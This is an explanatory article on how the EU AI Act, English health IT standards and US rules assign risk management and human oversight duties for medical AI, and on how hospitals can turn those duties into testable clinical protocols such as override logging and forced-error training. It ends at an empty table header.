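# Turning legal duties of risk management and human oversight into clinical protocols for medical AI

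## The legal duties and who holds them

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning or related methods to help diagnose, monitor, prioritise or treat patients, or to handle the related paperwork. Hospitals use it to flag suspected bleeding on brain scans, warn nurses when a patient is getting worse, rank arrivals in an emergency department and draft notes from recorded consultations. Lawmakers have responded with two broad duties. Risk management means repeatedly finding hazards, estimating risk, choosing controls and checking that the controls work. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an AI system and its outputs, with the ability and authority to intervene. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out both duties in the most detail. The United Kingdom and the United States have some similar requirements in health service standards, medical device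 law and anti-discrimination rules.

These legal duties cover whole classes of product, and their wording is too general to serve as working instructions. Under the AI Act, a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text of the duties on organisations that use AI. A ward manager has to turn that requirement into a rota. A deterioration alert runs 168 hours a week and a full-time nurse works perhaps 37.5, so keeping one overseer on duty at all times takes at least five trained people, before allowing for leave and sickness. The Act does not specify whether a nurse may silence the system, how long the training should last or who covers nights. A clinical protocol, a written local procedure, should answer these questions by setting out who does what, what prompts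 them to act, how quickly they must do it and what they must record. Before writing one, a hospital has to know which duties are its own, because several of the best-known ones fall on the company that sold the software.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act sorts duties by role. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), a statement for the European Society of Radiology, gives a hospital, a clinic and a radiology practice as examples of deployers. The radiologist who uses the system is normally neither provider nor deployer. She works under the hospital's authority, and the Act affects her through the tasks the hospital assigns to her.

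A hospital that builds its own prediction model and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the deployer. Article 25 also turns a deployer into a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an emergency department that used a general chatbot to rank arriving patients would clearly become a provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and specified that the original provider must then supply technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores this restriction takes on the full duties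 of a provider without any right to the documents it would need to meet them.

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, the most heavily regulated class that the Act permits. A clinical system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Medical AI usually becomes high-risk through medical device law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the vast majority of AI medical devices need such an assessment, so they are automatically high-risk. This is because the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, where manufacturers cannot certify themselves. Certain class I devices may not be high-risk under this rule, because it applies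 only when an outside assessment is required. Kotter and colleagues therefore overstate the rule when they write that products under the device regulation are automatically high-risk. A hospital can usually check whether a device needed an outside assessment by looking on the label for a four-digit number beside the CE mark, which identifies the outside body.

A system can also be high-risk because it falls under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes systems for emergency healthcare patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Kotter and colleagues ask whether emergency patient triage includes radiology tools that move urgent scans to the top of the reading list, and they wanted the European Commission to answer this in its guidelines. They would treat these tools as high-risk in any event, since moving one patient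 up the list moves another down. Whether the tools fall under Annex III still matters, because Annex III systems carry extra duties and an earlier start date.

The Omnibus slightly narrowed the class. AI that serves only user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This change might exclude a feature that predicts when a scanner will need servicing, but it would not exclude a diagnostic program, because the program is itself a medical device.

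### What the provider must build

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to run a continuous risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies and estimates the known and foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and does the same for foreseeable misuse. It adds what it learns from monitoring after sale, and then chooses controls. It must first remove or reduce the risk by design, then mitigate what remains, then inform and train the deployer. The provider must judge the residual risk, the risk that remains after these controls, to be acceptable.

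Article 9(3) limits the risk management duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider can lower the false alarm rate of a deterioration alert and print the rate in the manual, but it can't change a ward where one nurse covers fourteen beds at night and the alert goes to a telephone that nobody carries. That hazard comes from how the hospital runs the ward, and Article 9 makes no one responsible for managing it.

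Article 14, on human oversight, also addresses the provider first. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out two types of oversight measures: those the provider builds into the system and those the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Legally, this list is a specification for the product, though readers often take it for a set of tasks for clinicians. Each item also leaves a decision to the hospital.

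| Article 14(4) | What the provider must make possible | What the hospital still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understanding the system's capacities and limits, and spotting anomalies and unexpected performance | Who looks, how often, and what counts as an anomaly on this ward |
| (b) | Staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny | Training, workload, and how to check that staff really do scrutinise outputs |
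| (c) | Interpreting the output correctly | What a given score obliges a nurse or doctor to do |
| (d) | Deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output | Who may override, and where they record the reason |
| (e) | Intervening, or halting the system in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure | Who may stop it out of hours, and what staff use in its place |

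Item (d) is stronger than it seems. Under the Act, clinicians should be able to override the system, meaning reject or change what it proposed, "in any particular situation". A local rule that made staff follow a risk score without exception would remove this option, which the provider had to build in. Item (b) is weaker because it requires only awareness, and a doctor can understand automation bias and still accept a wrong flag.

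Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a clinician to check each AI output before it affects a patient. Article 14 requires a double check only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match. Oversight of medical systems must be proportionate to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A hospital that wants a clinician to check every output must base that requirement on the provider's instructions, professional rules or its own view of the risk.

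### What the hospital must do

The hospital's own duties are in Article 26, which the Omnibus did not amend. The hospital must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, which in effect makes those instructions binding. If the instructions for a fracture detector require a radiologist to read every image, an emergency department that lets junior doctors discharge patients based on the software's output alone is in breach, however well the software performs.

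The hospital, as deployer, must also assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources to carry out the measures the provider has indicated, so the hospital decides the rota. An inspector would have little reason to object to a nurse holding the role instead of a doctor, but could object if the nurse had no authority to act on what she saw.

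The hospital must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only to the extent that it controls the data. Hospitals control more of the data than they may think. If a deterioration alert depends on breathing rate and night staff leave that field blank in three out of ten sets of observations, the hospital is responsible for closing the gap. It is also responsible for correcting a scanner setting that the provider's instructions exclude.

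Hospitals have two separate reporting duties when monitoring the system. The first applies if the hospital has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, whether or not a patient has been harmed. The hospital must then suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The second applies if the hospital identifies a serious incident, which it must report immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. A protocol that mentions only "incidents" will miss the first duty, which is the one that requires the hospital to suspend use.

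If the hospital controls the logs that the system generates automatically, it must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Complaints and inquests often begin later than that. If the supplier holds the logs on its own servers, the hospital needs a contract that gives it access to them.

Hospitals have three further duties that are easy to overlook. As an employer, a hospital must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system to which those workers will be subject. An alert system that records how fast each nurse responds would plausibly qualify. The hospital must also use the provider's information in its data protection impact assessment, where data protection law requires one, and cooperate with the authorities.

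Article 26 does not require the hospital to keep a list of hazards or run its own risk management process. It also does not require local validation, which means testing a system on the hospital's own patients, equipment and data before relying on it. The rules on input data and monitoring come closest to requiring this. A hospital could comply fully with Article 26 and still discover only after it starts using the system that it performs badly on its patients.

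The Omnibus changed three things around Article 26. First, it softened the general duty of AI literacy in Article 4, which has applied to hospitals since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) correctly reports that the first paragraph of the new Article 4 still binds deployers, although the law firm Cooley describes the duty as having shifted towards the Commission and the member states. The softer wording does not change Article 26, so the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence, even though general staff may need only some support.

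The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. It does not require them to look for bias, but it removes one common excuse for not looking. The safeguards are demanding: deployers must tightly control access to the data, not transfer it to other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

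The amended Article 96 names Article 26 among the subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines. No deadline goes with it.

### Duties that attach only to Annex III systems

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for Annex III systems, so hospitals do not owe one for every AI medical device, though managers often assume they do. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. In the assessment, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

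A public hospital must therefore carry out the assessment when it installs an emergency triage system, but not when it installs a class IIa program that measures lung nodules, although both are high-risk. The Omnibus reduced the work slightly. The hospital may cite or copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire.

Two duties in Article 26 also apply only to Annex III systems. Deployers must inform people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Deployers that are public authorities must also meet the registration rules of Article 49, and must not use a system that should be in the EU database but is not. The department's duties for the radiology worklist tool therefore depend on whether it counts as emergency patient triage. If it does, the department must carry out an assessment, notify patients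 and perhaps register; otherwise, the AI Act requires none of these. Until the Commission settles the matter, doing the assessment anyway is a sensible precaution that adds little work, since much of its content has to go into the protocol in either case.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. A system in both groups is subject to both dates, and nothing in the amended Article 113 exempts it from the earlier one.

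Article 111(2) gives older systems a grace period. If the provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the hospital's duties are also deferred. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The safer reading is that this deadline ends the grace period for older systems and gives new ones no extra time, because it appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market. Cooley, however, presents it as a general deadline for the public sector. Whether a given public hospital is a "public authority" may depend on national law.

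Suppose a private hospital owns a fracture detector first sold in the EU in March 2026. If the design never changes significantly, the hospital never comes under Article 26 for that product. If the provider rebuilds the model in January 2029, the hospital's duties begin with the new version. A public authority using the same unchanged detector has until August 2030 to comply. For an emergency triage system first sold in January 2028, the duties apply from the first day. A sepsis alert certified as a medical device and first sold that same month is covered by the grace period, because the date for devices is still seven months away. Hospitals will therefore need to know when each model was first sold and how its design has changed since, which few equipment registers record.

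Providers' duties may yet shrink. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own laws already give equal protection. Article 26 is not affected. Risk management is a likely candidate for limits, since device law already requires it of manufacturers. Human oversight looks much harder to limit because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, the Medical Device Regulation does not require it.

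A larger change, taking medical devices largely out of the AI Act, is still possible. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025 in a reform of the device regulations that would make device law the main framework. In the separate Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament sought something similar by moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery. Hogan Lovells concluded in May 2026 that the two regimes would probably continue to apply side by side. Taylor Wessing saw the question as more open and expected it to be debated mainly in the coming revision of the device regulations.

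Hospitals have as much at stake here as manufacturers, although most of the commentary treats this as a manufacturer's problem. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 26 is not among them. If medical devices were moved to Section B, the hospital's duties to assign oversight, keep logs and suspend a risky system would lose their basis in the Act, and device law has no ready replacement for the oversight duty. A protocol would survive such a change if it cited the provider's instructions and patient safety as its grounds, as well as the Article numbers.

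### The United Kingdom: a risk management duty on the hospital

In England, two health IT standards fill the gap that Article 26 leaves. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to run a proportionate clinical risk management process, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the organisations that deploy the systems to assess and manage the clinical risks of their own installation. The hospital's main records are a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log is a maintained list of the ways a system could harm patients, with the risk, controls and owner of each. The safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The fourteen-bed night shift that falls outside Article 9 would be recorded in a DCB0160 hazard log.

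The standards have less legal force than their reputation suggests. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which means taking them into account and having a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since created stronger powers. Since July 2025, bodies have had to comply with information standards made under the new procedure, and since February 2026 this duty can extend to IT suppliers. But the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018 and remain under the old rule until NHS England revises them. NHS England held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025, and every group wanted the requirements to be mandatory, named AI governance as a gap, and said the existing means of enforcement were insufficient.

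The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) on 10 September. Its proposals included stronger enforcement powers for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), but this does not change what a hospital must do today. For now, an English hospital has a fuller duty of risk management than a French or German hospital has under the AI Act, but the English duty rests on softer law.

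### The United States: product law, bias rules and the states

American federal law regulates medical AI software more than the hospitals that use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves devices and regulates their makers, but it does not regulate how doctors practise. Federal law has no counterpart to Article 26 that requires hospitals in general to assign overseers, keep logs or suspend a risky system.

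The nearest federal duty on hospitals comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI models. Since May 2025, covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The resulting procedure is quite different from a European one, because it starts with an inventory of tools and their input variables and can end without anyone being assigned to monitor the system in use.

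Some states go further and require a human decision or check. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity when a health insurer uses AI in the review. Since the same date, California has also required clinics and hospitals to add a disclaimer to patient messages about clinical matters written by generative AI, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis since September 2025 if they review the records it creates and tell the patient that they use AI. A hospital group that operates in both states therefore needs a review step and a record of who read what, to show that its messages in California are exempt from the disclaimer and that its practitioners in Texas met the legal condition of review.

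### When a clinician's review decides whether software is a medical device

The rules described so far govern how people should oversee a product whose legal status is already settled. In some cases, the expectation of human review affects that status, because it helps keep software out of device regulation altogether.

In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must display or analyse medical information, it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it does not qualify even if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations.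 A program that suggests antibiotics and shows the guideline, the patient data and the reasoning behind each suggestion can meet all four. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the conditions, saying that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

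Britain reaches a similar result with a different legal test, which is the purpose the manufacturer intends, judged from its instructions, labels and advertising. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, applies this test to nine examples of AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes. Five are not medical devices. They transcribe, summarise, structure data, suggest clinical codes for conditions named aloud, or draft letters, and a clinician reviews the result in all five. The other four are devices, although a clinician also reviews the result in three of them. Of those three, one offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses. Another suggests diagnoses with little or no reasoning shown, which is close to what the American statute rules out. The third does exactly what an unregulated summariser does, but its maker advertises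 that it "guides diagnosis". The fourth device files its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's review.

In Britain, therefore, review of a tool's output supports a claim that the tool is clerical, but the claim fails if the tool has a medical purpose. A disclaimer does not help if the sales material suggests such a purpose. The examples also do not settle how to classify a scribe that files its summaries unreviewed but places no orders.

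The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products may now face different rules because their makers market them differently, and that a summary which informs a diagnosis is decision support "in all but name". The objection is strong, because a wrong drug dose in a summary does the same harm however the product is marketed. The MHRA would presumably reply that the statute defines a device by its purpose, and that a regulator cannot rewrite the statute in guidance. That is legally correct, but it leaves hospitals to manage the risk.

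EU law gives less weight to a doctor's review. Software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is a medical device even if a doctor checks every output, and it usually falls into a class that requires outside certification.

When a hospital uses an AI scribe that is not regulated as a medical device, it has to rely on the clinician's check for protection that device regulation would otherwise help provide. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to trusts that the MHRA's chief executive also signed, sets out for boards the expectation that users review, validate and approve AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for patient care. Boards should also have a process for reviewing any change in function that might alter a product's regulatory status. Such a change is easy to miss because a supplier can add an "insights"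 button in a routine update, after which the ward may be using a medical device that nobody has assessed as one.

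## Turning a legal duty into a written procedure

Once a hospital knows which legal duties are its own, it has to write them down as instructions that a registrar can follow on a night shift. The legal wording is too general to serve as those instructions. In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had marked 82 student answers. They were given a similarly general instruction, to check that the marks were valid and look for errors, and had 20 minutes. Participants often tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. They said they needed, among other things, a clear account of their role and tasks. Four workshops on marking exams are limited evidence for medicine,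 but a radiologist who is told only to "oversee the AI" is in much the same position.

### Six things to settle for each clause

A more reliable method is to take one legal clause at a time and settle six things:

1. The person: which role does the task, on which shifts, and who stands in.
2. The trigger: the event that starts the task, described so that two colleagues would agree on whether it has happened.
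3. The action: what the person does, in terms that a colleague could observe.
4. The time limit: how long the person has, counted from the trigger.
5. The record: what the person or the software writes down, and where.
6. The test: how someone else finds out whether all this happens in practice.

Most local policies cover the person and the action, at least loosely. The test is the easiest part to leave out, but an inspector or a coroner will want to see it. Two clauses from Article 14 show the difference a test makes. Both examples use software that flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans, and their figures are illustrative.

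### "Able to override"

A weak version of this duty reads:

> Clinicians may override the AI at any time, using their professional judgement.

This is legally sound and almost useless. A registrar can't tell from it whether she may overrule a flag before a consultant has seen the scan, whether ignoring a flag counts as overriding it, or where to record what she did. A usable version is longer:

> The radiologist who reports the scan decides whether it shows a bleed. If this reading differs from the software's result, the radiologist selects "disagree with AI" and a reason before signing the report. If the software missed a bleed, the radiologist also phones the referring doctor within 15 minutes of seeing it, because the scan will have waited in the ordinary queue. The reporting system stores both results, the reason, the radiologist's name and the time. Each month the AI lead compares the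 software's results with the signed reports and counts the disagreements that have no reason attached.

In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), also recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the responsible person finally did.

The monthly comparison matters because the override log alone doesn't show whether any overrides are missing. Suppose the department reads 600 head scans in a month and the signed reports contradict the software on 18 of them. If the log has six entries, radiologists left two-thirds of their overrides unrecorded, and anyone relying on the log would think they disagreed with the software on 1% of scans rather than 3%.

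The clause also concerns the ability to override the software, which staff can have without using. A month with no overrides might mean that the software was right every time, or that nobody on the night shift knows how to reject a flag. The hospital can check by asking a few night staff to reject a flag on a training system while someone watches.

### "Aware of automation bias"

The weak version of this one is familiar to anyone who has worked in a large organisation:

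> All users must complete annual e-learning on automation bias and remain alert to the risk of over-reliance.

The record it produces is a list of people who clicked through some slides. AESIA has a better idea, which it calls a forced error mode. The provider builds in a setting that makes the system produce wrong outputs on purpose, and the hospital uses it to see whether staff notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. A procedure based on this might read:

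> Each radiologist reads 20 archived head scans on the training system before first using the software, every six months after that, and within two weeks of a major update. The software's result is wrong on five of the 20. The training system stores every answer. Within a week, the AI lead goes through any wrong results the radiologist accepted with them. A radiologist who accepted two or more repeats the session.

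If the provider offers no such mode, the department can build the set from scans in its own archive where the override log shows that the software was wrong.

Five wrong results are too few to grade an individual. A radiologist who accepts one wrong result in five on average has a 26% chance of accepting two or more and having to repeat the session. One who accepts two in five still has a 34% chance of passing. The individual score can therefore justify a conversation but is a poor basis for discipline. Twelve radiologists together review 60 wrong results, enough to distinguish a department that accepts about 10% of them from one that accepts 30%. Kotter and colleagues called for surrogate measures of the quality of oversight, and the share of wrong results accepted across the department is a plausible candidate. It probably overstates the department's performance, because people look more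 carefully when they know they are being tested, and the software in the test is wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate in clinical use.

### Two layers and three levels of oversight

Both procedures concern a radiologist looking at one scan, but some faults only show up across many scans. Suppose a new scanner setting makes the software miss small bleeds, and five radiologists each correct one miss in the same month. Each has done the job properly, but none knows about the other four misses.

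Hospitals can use the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) to see whom their protocols have left out. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, separates two layers. The task layer covers the clinical work, such as reading a scan, along with the software, the doctors who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people assigned to monitor that work and intervene in it, along with their tools and their place in the organisation. The same person can have a role in both layers. A radiologist reading a scan belongs to the task layer, but she also acts as an overseer when she rejects a false flag and reports it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a stricter standard than whether someone has been assigned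 to do it.

They divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing results over days or weeks and changing the software, the training or the workflow. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations. People at every level monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did. They can pass a problem they cannot fix to another level.

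The paper includes a blank template and four completed ones, including one for AI-supported reading of head CT scans.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Radiologists reporting the scans | Senior radiologists, scanner leads, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies |
| Monitor | Flags, heat maps and confidence scores, continuously, against their own reading | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT faults and incidents, weekly or monthly and after any incident or update | Audit findings, adverse event notices and signs of unapproved use, periodically and after serious incidents |
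| Assess | Likely harm to this patient | Scale, persistence and clinical effect of a repeated fault | Breach of the approved use or of permitted risk |
| Decide | By clinical judgement, with fixed escalation rules for critical findings | Through a safety review board or similar body | By formal regulatory procedure |
| Intervene | Override or ignore the output, look again, seek a second opinion, escalate | Recalibrate or retrain the software, narrow its use, change protocols, suspend it | Require retraining or recertification, restrict or withdraw approval |

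This defines the roles well, but it is not yet a protocol. It sets no time limits in hours or minutes, and "weekly or monthly" has to become a specific date in someone's diary. It also leaves a gap in the records, because radiologists may ignore an output at their own discretion and document clinically significant discrepancies only where local rules require it. The systemic team is supposed to notice clusters of overrides, but it can't if radiologists don't have to record the flags they ignore. The override rule above closes this gap by requiring an entry for every disagreement.

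Most of the power at the compliance level lies outside the hospital, but the hospital still needs its own person to deal with regulators and enforce the contract. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to mandate retraining of the model. In practice, a hospital can demand retraining only if its contract provides for it. Otherwise, its real power is to stop using the product. A shorter version of the same radiology example is closer to what a hospital needs, because it assigns each action to one role or body. The radiology governance committee limits the software to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the digital health team and reports to the vendor.

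The framework also helps find out why a procedure fails. Gaube and colleagues hold that monitoring depends on whether the overseer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly, and that intervention depends on whether the overseer can act and whether the action is feasible at that moment. If the override log is nearly empty, a problem with any of these is a possible cause to check. The flag may sit in a window that nobody opens, or among a dozen similar icons. Staff may not know what a score of 0.6 means. The registrar may lack the login permission to reject a flag, or rejecting one may take nine clicks when 40 scans are waiting.

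The evidence for the template is thin. Teams of co-authors completed it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT. The hiring case showed that responsibility could fall between two official overseers. The paper reports no trial of whether hospitals using the template catch more errors.

### A ten-step roadmap and an invented cancer centre

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, organise the same work into a roadmap of ten steps in four phases, following the order in which a hospital buys and runs a system. In the first phase, the hospital sets up a governance committee, lists its AI systems and classifies them by risk. In the second, it assesses the effect on fundamental rights, manages risks and reviews the vendor's documentation. The worked example adds a local test on 100 past cases, though whether 100 is enough depends on what the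 test has to detect. The third phase covers staff training, human oversight and communication with patients, and the last covers registration, reporting and continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a European Commission study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

To illustrate the steps, the authors invent an oncology centre that buys "BreastCancer-AI". The system combines imaging, pathology and clinical data to sort patients with advanced breast cancer into risk groups and suggest an order of treatments. Specialists use it at the tumour board, the meeting where they discuss cases and agree treatment plans. Three of the centre's rules are specific enough to test against the six questions.

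If the AI's recommendation differs from the board's initial consensus, the board must explicitly discuss the AI's reasons. This rule has a clear trigger and a clear action, and it adds little time. A board that hears 12 cases and disagrees with the AI on three might spend an extra 15 minutes. But the rule works only if the board reaches its consensus before it sees the recommendation. If members see the AI's suggestion first, they may shift towards it, and then there is no disagreement to trigger the discussion. A usable version would have the chair record the board's provisional plan before opening the recommendation.

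The contract requires the vendor to provide a root cause analysis within 48 hours of any high-priority incident. This is the only one of the three rules with a deadline in hours, but it still needs a definition of "high-priority", a person to apply it, and a starting point for the 48 hours. Two days may be too short to find out why a model failed, and it is a long time to keep using a system that may be faulty. The hospital would do better to ask for a first report within 48 hours and a full analysis later, and to decide in advance what staff do in the meantime. The hospital itself must still report a serious incident immediately, without waiting for the vendor's analysis.

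If anyone detects systematic errors or safety concerns, the AI clinical lead can immediately switch off the recommendations, and the system then only displays the patient's data. This is the best of the three, because the board loses only the suspect advice. The rule needs to name a deputy for when the lead is on holiday and require an occasional drill to check that the switch works.

Another of the centre's rules fails the six questions. The vendor trained the system mainly on North American and European patients, so the centre tells clinicians to apply "extra scrutiny" to patients of Asian or African descent, which nobody could observe or audit. The centre could instead require a concrete action, such as having a second oncologist review every such case in which the board plans to follow the AI. This would take up specialist time, and the centre would have to justify treating these patients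 differently.

The example is hypothetical, so the three near misses in the centre's first quarterly report and the improved performance after a year are not evidence that the roadmap works.

### Checking the roadmap against the law

The roadmap needs three corrections before a hospital adopts it, the first to its timetable. Dennstädt and colleagues urge hospitals to be ready by August 2026, but about six weeks after they published, the Omnibus moved that deadline to December 2027 or later.

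An error that creates more work is the roadmap's instruction to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for every high-risk system. The duty covers only Annex III systems, according to the official text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*) and the law firm Freshfields. BreastCancer-AI would be high-risk only as a medical device, so the centre would not have to do the assessment. If a hospital had 30 high-risk systems and only one, for emergency triage, fell under Annex III, it would carry out 30 assessments under the roadmap and one under the Act. Dennstädt and colleagues do allow a lighter version for diagnostic tools under close human oversight, which reduces the extra work.

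The duty can apply to private hospitals. *Recital 96*, an explanatory note to the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, includes healthcare among the public services that private entities may provide. A hospital covered by the duty must complete the assessment before first use, send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment.

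The hypothetical centre's assessment was still worth doing because it revealed the gap in the training data. A hospital with no legal duty to do such an assessment should look for the same problem and record it in its hazard log.

The third correction is to the claim by Dennstädt and colleagues that the provider must supply the hospital with a comprehensive technical file. Under Article 11, as AESIA also explains, that file is for the authorities and the bodies that certify products, while the hospital is normally entitled to the instructions for use. A hospital that wants the validation studies should require them in the contract before it signs, when it has the most leverage.

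### The Spanish regulator's version

AESIA's guide is an official attempt to turn a legal duty into a procedure. It gives practical measures for each item of Article 14 and states who should carry them out. It dates from December 2025, and AESIA said it would update the guide once the Omnibus became law.

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that could serve as evidence, 11 of them for the deployer alone. Eight of those 11 set out what the system must do about risk management, data, accuracy and other matters that the Act assigns to the provider. They might help a hospital write a tender but are of little use once it has bought a finished product. The other three are worth having: the governance model, the level of autonomy the hospital has chosen, and the procedure for that level. All of these documents describe intentions. To show that staff carried them out, a hospital would need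 the double record of proposed and final actions and the results of the forced error sessions.

AESIA goes further than the Act on autonomy. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. In its example, a smart insulin pump proposes the next dose and a doctor approves or adjusts it before the patient takes it. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the pump adjusts background insulin by itself while the patient sleeps. The patient oversees it in real time, and clinicians normally review the data every quarter. A pump that recalculated every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day under AESIA's approach. That approach could suit a device that proposes a few doses a day, but it would make an automatic pump unusable. A hospital therefore has to know how often a system acts before it can decide who should approve what.

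### What patients are told

Summaries of the law tend to overstate what hospitals must tell patients about AI. Deployers must inform patients about the use of high-risk AI only if the system falls under Annex III, but Kotter and colleagues write that the duty covers all high-risk AI. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation on request, also only for Annex III systems and only when a decision significantly affects the person. Data protection law separately requires hospitals to tell patients how they use their data.

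Article 50 covers systems that deal with people directly, whether or not they are high-risk. The law firm COBALT notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026 and that the Omnibus did not postpone them. The main duty, in Article 50(1), requires the provider to design a chatbot or symptom checker so that people know they are dealing with AI, although Dennstädt and colleagues place this duty on hospitals. A hospital that built the chatbot itself is the provider. Otherwise, its part is to make sure that its website doesn't hide the notice. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output as artificial, and the European Union gave those with products already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Dennstädt and colleagues cite Article 52 for this marking duty, so a hospital that copies their references should change the number to 50.

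The Commission has issued draft guidelines on Article 50 and on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A hospital should check its patient notices against the final versions.

National law determines whether patients must also consent. Kotter and colleagues ask whether consent to AI should be separate or part of the existing consent for a scan, and prefer whichever is simpler for patients to understand. The invented cancer centre adds the AI to its consent forms. A patient who is asked for consent can refuse, so the tumour board would need a way to discuss her case without the AI, which the example does not cover. If the hospital means only to inform patients, a notice is more honest than a consent form.

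The table applies the method to the clauses discussed here. The intervals and sample sizes are suggestions that each hospital would adjust to its own workload.

| Legal clause | Hospital procedure | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
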